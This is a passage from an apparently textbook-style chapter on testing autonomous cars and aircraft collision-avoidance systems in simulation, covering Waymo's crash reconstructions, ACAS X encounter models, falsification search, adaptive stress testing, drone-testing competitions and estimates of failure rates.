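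This method works with any combination of sensors and can include phantom objects, which some earlier models of perception errors could not produce. However, it does not link errors to their physical causes, so the results show that failing to detect a vehicle at a junction is dangerous, but not how much fog or dirt it takes for a vehicle to go undetected. The results also come from one type of junction, and a drift in position that did little harm there could be much more serious on a narrow road with oncoming traffic.

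## Collisions and near misses

A team can deliberately stop a drone's motor in flight at a safe height, but it cannot stage a fatal car crash with people in the cars or fly two airliners at each other to see whether the warning comes in time. Test tracks use dummies and soft targets, and aviation tests keep the aircraft safely apart, so physical tests leave out the most dangerous part of the event. That part suits simulation well because it lasts a few seconds, usually involves two vehicles, and has an outcome that depends mainly on positions, speeds and reaction times once the software has detected the danger.

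Car developers rebuild real crashes in simulation and replace one of the drivers with their software. Aviation engineers use statistics from real flights to generate large numbers of fictional encounters between aircraft.

### Rebuilding a crash

A reconstruction works backwards from the evidence to the vehicles' movements before the impact. The evidence can include police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements, surveillance video and the car's event data recorder, which stores speed and braking just before a crash. Engineers can also estimate speed from the length of skid marks by solving the braking-distance formula from the parked van example, *v*²/2μ*g*, for *v*. Competent engineers can disagree by several kilometres per hour, because a 20-metre skid implies about 60 km/h if the friction coefficient μ was 0.7 and about 64 km/h if it was 0.8.

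*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which is partly in Waymo's taxi area. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or why. Records existed for 92 of the crashes, and the road in one of those had since changed too much. The researchers then kept only the roles Waymo's car could fill, which meant passenger vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 roles.

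The initiator is the road user who made the first unexpected move, and the responder is the one who had to react. These labels don't assign legal fault. In a typical case, the initiator turns left across the path of an oncoming car.

### Putting the software in a driver's place

Swapping the driver at a fixed point on the road would not be a fair test. Suppose that a driver doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone hit a car that had run a red light. From 100 metres away, the speeding driver reached the crash point in 3.4 seconds. Waymo's software keeps to the limit and would take 5 seconds, by which time the other car would be gone. Scanlon and colleagues therefore align the two vehicles:

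1. They remove any evasive action from the reconstruction and extend both vehicles' movements as if neither driver had noticed the other.
2. They find where and when the two paths would overlap.
3. They simulate Waymo's car on the same route without the other vehicle, and time its start so that it would reach that place at the same moment as the other vehicle.
4. They start the car far enough back that the other vehicle is beyond the range of its sensors, and let the software drive.

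The other vehicle follows its path regardless of what Waymo's car does, and the traffic lights change as they did in the reconstruction. If it was unknown when a light had turned amber, the researchers tried different times at half-second intervals and reported the worst result. The simulation omits most of the surrounding traffic because police records rarely describe it.

If the vehicles still collide, statistical models estimate the probability of a serious injury. For a collision between two cars, the models use the direction of the impact and each car's sudden change in velocity.

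### The results in Chandler

| Role that the software took over | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score as initiator is less informative than it looks, because Waymo designed its software not to make the original drivers' mistakes. Those drivers had run red lights, pulled out into gaps that were too small or drifted off the road. In the simulations, the software did none of these things, as intended.

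The responder role is a harder test. The software avoided all ten collisions with pedestrians. In the three crashes that were unchanged, another car hit the simulated car from behind. In the four that became less severe, another vehicle turned left in front of it at the last moment. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) summarised these results for the public, saying that the software avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which its car was struck from behind. Among the mitigated crashes, the risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one case but only from 48% to 37% in another.

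With 39 cases, the 82% success rate as responder has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 91%. A larger problem is that the sample contains only conflicts in which a human driver failed. If two equally good drivers each fail at random in one conflict out of ten, the second will avoid 90% of the first one's crashes when placed in the same conflicts. A high success rate in other people's crashes is therefore weak evidence of being the better driver.

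### Comparison with an attentive human

Many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so doing better than they did is an easy standard to meet. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. They call the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo wrote the paper in 2022, so the results describe software of that time.

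The model starts from an expectation, such as that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and its reaction time depends on how quickly enough evidence builds up that the expectation is wrong. Waymo fitted this timing to human behaviour in recorded traffic. When the model responds, it brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds. The researchers also simulated versions that swerve left or right while braking.

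Excluding the three collisions from behind left 36 responder cases. Waymo's software avoided 20 of them without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. The comparison covers the other 16.

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The reduction in the last row is 1 − Σ*p*ₛ/Σ*p*ₒ, where *p*ₒ is the risk of serious injury in an original crash and *p*ₛ is the risk in the simulated version. Crashes with a high original risk therefore count for more.

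A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The injury risks are better evidence, because the software had the lower risk in all six cases where the software, the model or both crashed. If the two were equally good, the software would have the lower risk in all six only about once in 64 tries. But all six cases involved a vehicle turning left, so they are weak evidence about other conflicts. The model had not begun to brake or swerve before three of its six collisions, and Scanlon and colleagues attribute the software's advantage mainly to its earlier response.

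The model also starts at the same speed as Waymo's car was travelling on its approach. It represents an attentive person who takes over from the software when the conflict begins, so it can't show whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly.

This limitation matters in a real collision from January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicted an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The speed limit had risen from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before the crash site, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026).

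If the modelled driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8.3 m/s², a driver who approached at 17 mph and hit the child at 14 mph must have been about 8.7 metres away when the child appeared. At 13 mph, the same driver would have stopped in 7.8 metres, just short of the child. Waymo's comparison supports the claim that its software reacted faster than a person would have, but it doesn't settle whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a line of cars outside a school.

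### Simulated crashes and real ones

Waymo's cars have since driven enough miles without a human driver to compare the simulations with real crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS comparison, breaks down 64 crashes over about 50 million miles by type. A rate ratio below 1 means Waymo's cars had fewer crashes of that type per mile than human drivers.

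| Type of crash | Avoided in the Chandler simulations | Real rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 of 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle runs into Waymo's car from behind | 0 of 3 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Intersection (in the real data, side-on and angled impacts) | 53 of 57 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
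| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The simulations broadly match the real-world record. Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead or crash on their own, but being hit from behind remains a problem. The simulations suggest better outcomes for cyclists than the record can support, though the record contains only three cyclist crashes. The comparison is also loose, because the Chandler crashes were all fatal and none of the 64 in the real-world record was.

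Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes from all the companies that report to the federal government, most of them Waymo's. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, whereas human drivers were struck and struck others equally often. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Jang compared shares, not crash rates, so the results can't show which group crashes less.

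### Drivers who react, and crashes no human has had

Scanlon and colleagues call it conservative to assume that the other driver does not react, because real drivers often brake before an impact. The assumption is usually conservative, but a left-turning driver who brakes may stop across a lane they would otherwise have cleared. Leaving out other traffic can also make the software look safer than it is. When the autonomous car brakes hard in the simulation, there is usually no vehicle behind to run into it, and no parked lorry blocks its view of the turning car.

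Studies differ in how they model other road users' reactions. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) keeps the other vehicle on a fixed path. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Waymo first simulated its own car. If the car's path crossed another road user's recorded path, Waymo also modelled that person's reaction where necessary. Of the 47 contacts in that data, 29 were simulated. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which generates collisions where drivers notice the risk and respond, mostly by braking, as they do in real crashes.

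A sample of human crashes also leaves out crashes that only an ADS would cause. In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, another robotaxi company. The car then dragged her. A simulation that stops at the first impact would miss the dragging. In each of two other crashes that year, two Cruise cars sideswiped each other. Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo car was the main contributor to 5 of the company's 64 crashes and possibly to another 5, although the software had initiated none of the 52 collisions in Chandler.

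Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and warn against treating their results as a comprehensive estimate of safety. Waymo also tests its software in thousands of other conflicts. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), these tests need realistic simulated perception, and some of the scenarios are entirely synthetic. Such scenarios can include situations that human drivers handle easily but software might not.

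### Collision avoidance in the air

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision within about the next minute and tells them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the current system, TCAS, chooses an instruction. It assumes both aircraft will continue at constant velocity, then compares a standard climb with a standard descent, each beginning after a five-second delay for the pilot. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest instruction that gives enough separation.

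Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the instruction in a table that engineers compute in advance, working backwards from the moment of collision. For each combination of relative altitude, climb rates, previous instruction and remaining time, they calculate the expected penalty for every instruction, weighting the possible movements of both aircraft by their probability. A collision has a very high penalty, while an alert or a reversed instruction has a small one. In flight, the other aircraft's exact position is uncertain, so the system averages the penalties over the likely positions and chooses the instruction with the lowest average penalty.

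ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. Drones often can't climb as fast, so the versions for uncrewed aircraft (Xu, sXu and Xr) use gentler climbs and descents and can also command turns.

### Generating encounters

To test these systems, engineers need a realistic supply of dangerous encounters. An encounter model is a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Katz and colleagues describe how engineers built models for the United States from nine months of radar data:

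1. They searched the radar tracks for aircraft that came close together, and extracted variables such as altitude, speed and climb rate.
2. They fitted a Bayesian network to the starting conditions. Such a network splits a joint probability into simpler conditional ones, for example *P*(altitude) × *P*(speed | altitude), so that the high-flying aircraft it generates also tend to be fast.
3. They fitted a second network that gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next.
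4. To create an encounter, they draw starting conditions from the first network and use the second to move the aircraft forward step by step.

If air traffic control guides the aircraft, the model generates the two tracks together, because a controller's instructions to one pilot depend on the other aircraft. For aircraft that fly by sight without this guidance, the model generates each track independently.

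### The risk ratio

Engineers then simulate the same encounters with and without the collision avoidance system. They usually count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point. The risk ratio is

*P*(NMAC with the system) / *P*(NMAC without it).

Suppose that 100,000 simulated encounters give these results.

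| | No NMAC with the system | NMAC with the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NMAC without the system** | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |
| **No NMAC without the system** | 97,980 | 20 | 98,000 |
| **Total** | 99,900 | 100 | 100,000 |

The risk ratio is 100/2,000 = 0.05, so the system removes 95% of the risk. It fails to prevent 80 NMACs and causes another 20, perhaps by telling a pilot to climb into an aircraft that would have passed safely above. If the engineers had tested only the 2,000 encounters that were dangerous without the system, they would have calculated 80/2,000 = 0.04 and missed the 20 NMACs it causes. The Chandler simulations can't reveal this kind of harm either, because they include only conflicts that ended in a crash.

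The risk ratio is a relative measure, so the absolute collision rate also depends on how often encounters occur. If an aircraft has one such encounter every 1,000 flight hours, the NMAC rate falls from 20 to 1 per million hours. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision, which would put the collision rate below one per ten million hours. Any error in the assumed encounter frequency changes this rate proportionally, even if the risk ratio is exactly right.

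Simulations of TCAS suggest that it reduces risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instead.

*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), which simulates air-taxi traffic, assumes a risk ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X, three times lower than the estimate for TCAS on both aircraft. The simulation did not include ACAS X and instead multiplied the collision risk by this ratio, so the resulting collision rates are not evidence that ACAS X performs that well.

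Near mid-air collisions are so rare in some studies that engineers deliberately generate a higher share of dangerous encounters and correct for this afterwards. They also use automated searches to find the most likely ways ACAS X could fail. In flight tests, the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters to check the simulator and find problems, though these were far too few to measure a small risk ratio. Nine months of ordinary flying then showed that the alerts and the tracking software still needed adjustments.

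### Small drones near the ground

The usual definition of an NMAC suits airliners much better than small drones. Its boundary is 305 metres wide and 61 metres high. If two airliners, modelled as boxes 36 metres wide and 12 metres high, were equally likely to pass each other at any point within the boundary, they would collide about 9% of the time. On the same assumption, two drones 1 metre wide and 30 centimetres high would collide about once in 15,000 times. Counting NMACs under this definition would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger between two drones, and researchers have proposed smaller boundaries.

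Drones also fly differently from aeroplanes, so a model built from aeroplane tracks contains few aircraft that hover beside a bridge or fly back and forth over a field. Engineers have adapted encounter models to small drones using other data, such as maps of infrastructure that drones might inspect. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) builds drone encounters from public data, and *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) gives guidance on which existing models suit low-altitude tests. Without enough data, for example on new types of aircraft, modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

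*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) includes encounters between a hovering aircraft and one that is circling, passing through, landing or taking off. Katz and colleagues report that telling such agile aircraft to change speed has shown little benefit just before a collision, though it may help keep them apart earlier.

The mix of encounters can change the result as much as the system does. Suppose a drone's system has a risk ratio of 0.05 against passing aircraft and 0.4 against aircraft that take off beneath it. If passing aircraft account for 90% of the NMACs that would happen without the system, the overall risk ratio is 0.085. If they account for half, it is 0.225. Moving the same drone from farmland to the edge of an airfield could therefore more than double its risk ratio without any change to the software.

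## Searching for failures

A risk ratio summarises thousands of encounters, but an engineer who wants to repair a system needs individual failures to study. Falsification is the search for one scenario in which the system breaks a stated rule. Write ρ(*x*) for a score that is negative when the system breaks the rule in scenario *x*. The aim of falsification is to find any permitted *x* with

ρ(*x*) < 0.

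A failure rate, by contrast, is the probability that ρ(*X*) < 0 when *X* is a scenario drawn at random from real operation. A search concentrates on dangerous scenarios, so the share of its runs that fail does not measure how often the vehicle fails in real operation.

### The search loop

Most falsification programs repeat four steps.

1. Choose a value for each parameter, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance.
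2. Simulate the scenario.
3. Score how close the run came to breaking the rule.
4. Use the scores so far to propose new values.

If a car's speed *v* must stay below 120 for 20 seconds, the search program scores each simulation by the smallest value of 120 − *v*(*t*) in that time. A run that peaks at 115 scores 5, which makes it a better starting point for finding a failure than one that peaks at 90 and scores 30. The program stops when it finds a failure or runs out of simulations.

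Scores are harder to design for rules that combine several quantities. Suppose the engine must also stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute, and the combined score is the smaller of the two margins. At a speed of 100 and 4,600 revolutions per minute, the margins are 20 and 150, so the score is 20. If the engine speeds up to 4,700 revolutions per minute, the score doesn't change, even though the engine is proportionally much nearer its limit than the speed is.

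Search methods differ mainly in the fourth step. Random sampling draws each scenario without using the earlier scores. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if 1% of scenarios fail, and about three million if one in a million fails.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, picks those closest to failure as parents, mixes their values and changes some values slightly. One parent might have a fast car and a distant pedestrian, and the other a slow car and a nearby pedestrian. Their offspring could combine the fast car with the nearby pedestrian. The population can converge on a single kind of failure.

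A surrogate model, trained on earlier runs, predicts the score from the parameters without running the simulator. The search then simulates only the scenarios that the model predicts to be dangerous. These predictions can be badly wrong for scenarios unlike those in the earlier runs.

Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) compared eight falsification tools on simulated cars and other machines in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Most tools had ten attempts to break each rule, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows three rules for a car with an automatic gearbox. The reinforcement-learning tool learns from experience which throttle and brake inputs bring the car closer to breaking the rule. The language model proposes inputs based on the rule and the earlier scores.

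| Rule | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | never broken | 10 of 10 attempts, 31 runs on average | 10 of 10, 1 run |
| Engine stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds | 10 of 10, 19 runs | 10 of 10, 21 runs | 10 of 10, 1 run |
| After changing into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 of 10, 21 runs | 10 of 10, 41 runs | 10 of 10, 36 runs |

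The language model had the input names "throttle" and "brake", so it probably predicted immediately that full throttle would break a speed limit. A random search has to draw a high throttle and almost no brake several times in a row to find the same failure. For the gear rule, where failures were common and the input names were less informative, random sampling was the fastest of the three methods. Random sampling is therefore worth trying first, if only to check whether the problem needs a more sophisticated method.

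### Adaptive stress testing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) look for the *most likely* path to a failure, because a search can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for anyone to react.

Their method applies to simulators with random disturbances, such as gusts or other people's manoeuvres. Let *x*ₜ be the disturbance at step *t* and *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) its probability density when the simulation is in state *s*ₜ. The aim is to maximise the product

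*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × …

over all sequences of disturbances that end in a failure. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and learns from these rewards:

- log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus *R* if the run ends in a failure
- −*d* if it ends without one, where *d* is the distance by which the aircraft or vehicles missed each other.

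The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so more probable sequences score higher. If the bonus is large enough, the program first looks for any failure and then for a more probable one.

When Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, they had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was also too complicated for the search to control every disturbance explicitly, so the search supplied seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

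The search builds a tree of seeds and decides which branch to explore by comparing

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the branch's estimated total reward, *N* the number of visits to that point in the tree, *n* the number of times the search has taken the branch, and *c* a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

The team drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from an encounter model. For each, the search ran 2,000 simulated encounters of up to 50 seconds, varying how the pilots flew. The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X's instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones usually after three. The sensors had no noise.

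The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 encounters per search, it found one from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison with two aircraft and equal computing time, random sampling found none. The starting positions were already likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose the worst manoeuvres it could find, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

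In one typical failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb was now below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X told all three to hold the same climb rate. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. Normally only one aircraft gets conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go round it. The ACAS X developers already knew of this very rare problem and were working on it.

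### The UAV Testing Competition

The drone-testing competition has run annually since 2024. It compares search programs on PX4-Avoidance, PX4's camera-based obstacle-avoidance module. Each program receives a flight mission and places boxes in a rectangle of 70 by 40 metres. The boxes must stand on the ground without overlapping, rise above the drone's flight height and leave a safe route. The rules allowed four boxes in 2024 and three in 2025. The Aerialist test bench runs the flights.

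A flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 25 centimetres of a box, 2 points within a metre, 1 point within 1.5 metres and nothing otherwise. The organisers repeat each flight and score the test as

10 × average points / (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes).

A four-minute test with two boxes scores 3.1 if the drone always comes within 25 centimetres of a box. The same result with four boxes scores 0.8. The formula therefore gives higher scores to simpler layouts, which are also easier to build for a real flight.

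| Year | Simulated flights per mission | How the rules reward variety |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200 | Penalty for almost identical flight paths |
| 2025 | 100 | A quarter of the ranking depends on how little the box layouts overlap |
| 2026 | 100 | A quarter depends on the variety of layouts, another quarter on the variety of flight paths |

In 2024, Khatiri and colleagues ranked WOGAN-UAV first in a competition, with 53.7 points. WOGAN-UAV trains a generative network to produce layouts that cause failures. TUMB, which uses a tree search like the one for ACAS X, came second with 52.0. Surrealist, the organisers' baseline, scored 9.7.

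The 2025 edition used three missions (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025, *ICST 2025 UAV testing competition*). The winning program relied more on knowledge of the drone's route planner than on a clever search. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, knew that the planner favours headings close to the direction of the goal. Their program places one box across the route so that the drone goes round its shorter side, and a second, longer box at right angles to block the way back. The drone then has to fly an S-shaped path between the boxes. The program varies the boxes' sizes and angles at random, but it looks for only one kind of failure.

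Shrinah and Eder first tried each layout in a much simpler simulator to avoid wasting detailed simulations. It runs the same route planner on simplified depth images but leaves out the flight controller and most of the physics. The simulated drone flies in straight steps at up to 3 metres per second and slows down for sharp turns. Each planning cycle takes about 8 milliseconds to compute and represents 100 milliseconds of flight. Only layouts that bring this drone close enough to a box go on to the detailed simulator.

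Shrinah and Bennett (2025), in *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, estimate that 1,000 evaluations take about 100 hours in the detailed simulator, 1.5 hours in the simple one and 65 seconds with a neural network. The gap between the two simulators is larger than the tenfold difference Shrinah and Eder reported.

### Reusing one surrogate for many missions

A network trained on one mission would normally need new data for the next. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (November 2026), Shrinah, Bennett and Eder tried to avoid this by exploiting symmetry. Two boxes on a northbound route form the same problem as the same boxes on an eastbound route, rotated by 90 degrees. Their program picks one straight segment of the new mission, then rotates and shifts it onto a standard route. A small network then uses ten numbers describing two boxes to predict the drone's smallest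 clearance.

The program generates layouts at random and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance. It then swaps in other layouts that make the set more varied, as long as the network still predicts a clearance below 1.5 metres. Finally, it moves the boxes back to the real mission and runs the detailed simulator.

In 375 of 900 detailed runs (42%) over three new missions, the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. With the random generator that had produced the training data, this happened in about 10% of runs. However, training and validating the network took another 2,716 detailed runs. Counting those, the method took 3,616 runs to find 375 dangerous layouts for the new missions, roughly the same rate as the random generator. The method becomes worthwhile when a team reuses the network on further missions.

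The symmetry is also imperfect. The network's typical error rose from 0.50 metres on the standard route to 0.71 metres on the mission that crosses the box area once, 1.35 metres with two crossings and 1.46 metres with three. The network covers only one segment, so it misses encounters with the boxes on the other crossings. An error of 1.46 metres is almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold, but the search still succeeded 42% of the time on the three-crossing mission.

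Shrinah and colleagues also re-scored past competition entries on the three missions that all the editions shared. Their method would have come first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026, behind Intelligent-UAV-Gen. These rankings are unofficial. In 2026, for instance, entrants could choose between the testing conference ICST and the workshop SBFT, which ranked their entrants separately.

### Sharing a search between two car simulators

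*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026) divides a search between a simulator that needs little computing power and a more detailed one. The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether their verdicts would match. During the search, a scenario runs in the simpler simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise.

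They tested two pieces of driving software. Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, ran in CARLA and in a simple simulator that supplies the true positions of objects. FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran in BeamNG.tech, which has detailed vehicle physics, and in the two-dimensional CommonRoad. The simpler simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones.

The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, over six searches with each method.

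| Scenario and search time | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crosses (3 hours) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, car cuts in (2.5 hours) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change (6 hours) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Failures in the simpler simulators seldom recurred in the detailed simulation. Among scenarios that ran in both, only 6.5% of these failures recurred for one driving stack and 9.3% for the other. (Sorokin and colleagues give the lower figure for Autoware, but their agreement rates imply that it belongs to FrenetiX.) For each failure that both simulators showed, the simpler one produced about 10 to 14 false alarms and missed 3 to 8 failures. These figures contradict the paper's statement that misses were more common than false alarms.

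SimFusion also missed failures. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator, 20% of those for the pedestrian scenario and 16% of those for FrenetiX failed in the more detailed one.

It is not entirely clear why SimFusion did so well. In the pedestrian scenario, it ran only 14% more scenarios than the detailed-only search but found more than three times as many failures. Choosing between the simulators at random also worked surprisingly well. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX. In the pedestrian and FrenetiX searches, most of the improvement seems to come from mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier.

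Training the classifier for Autoware took 7.4 hours of simulation. Spread over six pedestrian searches, this training raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone.

### What a failure is worth

Some failures come from scenarios that could not occur. In one near collision in the ACAS X study, it was unclear whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. In the drone competition, boxes that form a wall across the route would make any drone fail, so the rules forbid them. A path planner can check that a gap exists, but the drone may still be unable to detect the gap or turn sharply enough to fly through it. Limits on the search can also be too strict. Shrinah and colleagues kept the boxes within an area that suited their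 network, and they suspect that this made the flights too similar.

Other scenarios could happen, but the collision in them can't be avoided. In some ACAS X encounters, one aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another just as they were about to pass, which left too little time to respond. For a car, a braking-distance calculation can identify many such cases. For more complicated systems, Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that the older TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided.

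If TCAS avoids a collision that the other system doesn't, the collision was probably avoidable. The comparison isn't exact, because once the two systems give different instructions, the simulated pilots may also manoeuvre differently. Even if both systems fail, a better one might have succeeded.

Near-duplicates inflate the count of failures. Those 28 near collisions came from 10 starting positions. In SimFusion's pedestrian scenario, the surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as the detailed-only search. But when the researchers grouped all the failures by features such as speed and smallest distance, the surrogate method's failures covered 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed-only search and 94% for SimFusion.

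Grouping failures helps engineers decide which to examine first, but the groups depend on the chosen features, and failures that look alike can have different causes. Scenarios that look different can also produce the same behaviour. In the re-scored 2026 competition, Shrinah and colleagues' method had the most varied box layouts on all three missions, but its flight paths were among the least varied.

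A failure may also be too unlikely to matter. Adaptive stress testing addresses this by ranking failures by likelihood, but the rankings depend on how accurately it models the disturbances. Lee and colleagues judged sudden aggressive manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. The probability densities assigned to failures are also hard to interpret. One near collision had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is not a probability and can't be converted into collisions per flight hour.

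Fixing a very rare failure can make the system worse overall. ACAS X could intervene earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system has none. One rule required the car to stay below a speed of 120. Random sampling found no violation of it in ten attempts of 1,500 runs each, while three other tools found one every time.

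Here, 15,000 randomly sampled runs without a failure at least show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.02% of scenarios drawn in the same way fail. A guided search can't support such an estimate, because each run depends on the earlier ones.

Some tools still try to calculate a bound on the share of the search space that contains failures. Part-X was the only one in Khandait and colleagues' comparison to do so. For a rule about the gaps between five cars in a line, it found violations in all ten attempts but put the upper limit of the failing share at zero. Random sampling found violations of the same rule in six of ten attempts, so the true share can't be zero.

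A search can't find a failure whose cause the simulator leaves out, however long it runs. In the cut-in scenario, the less detailed simulator ran 3,675 tests over six searches and produced no confirmed failures, while the detailed simulator produced 129 per search. Formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively, can prove that the model contains no failures, but Lee and colleagues note that large systems often have to be simplified first.

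Developers can test the search by planting a known fault in the software and checking whether the search finds it. If it does, finding no failures in the unmodified software is better evidence that faults of that kind are absent, though it remains weak evidence about other kinds.

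## Estimating how often a system fails

Estimating a failure rate from a list of failures requires weighting each failure by how often its circumstances arise in real operation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the Autoware driving software, in 14 types of simulated scenario. The simulated car collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 2.6% of runs with a left turn across oncoming traffic. The turns would still cause more crashes overall if the car met them more than about 31 times as often as it met such pedestrians. The two percentages also partly reflect the testers' choices, because Liu and colleagues deliberately drew more cases from the riskier combinations of speed and distance.

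To get an overall rate, Zhao and colleagues divide the operational design domain into logical scenarios and add up

θ = *f*₁θ₁ + *f*₂θ₂ + …,

where *f*ᵢ is the share of real situations that belong to scenario *i*, and θᵢ is the probability that the system fails in one of them. Software engineers call the shares the operational profile.

The shares depend partly on the system. A car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will meet sudden cut-ins more often, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Shares taken from human driving may therefore be wrong for an ADS, which is one reason to simulate whole trips as well as fixed scenarios.

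### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest estimate comes from drawing *N* scenarios with their real frequencies and counting the fraction that fail. If the true failure probability is *p*, the standard error of this fraction, relative to *p*, is

√((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)) ≈ 1/√(*Np*).

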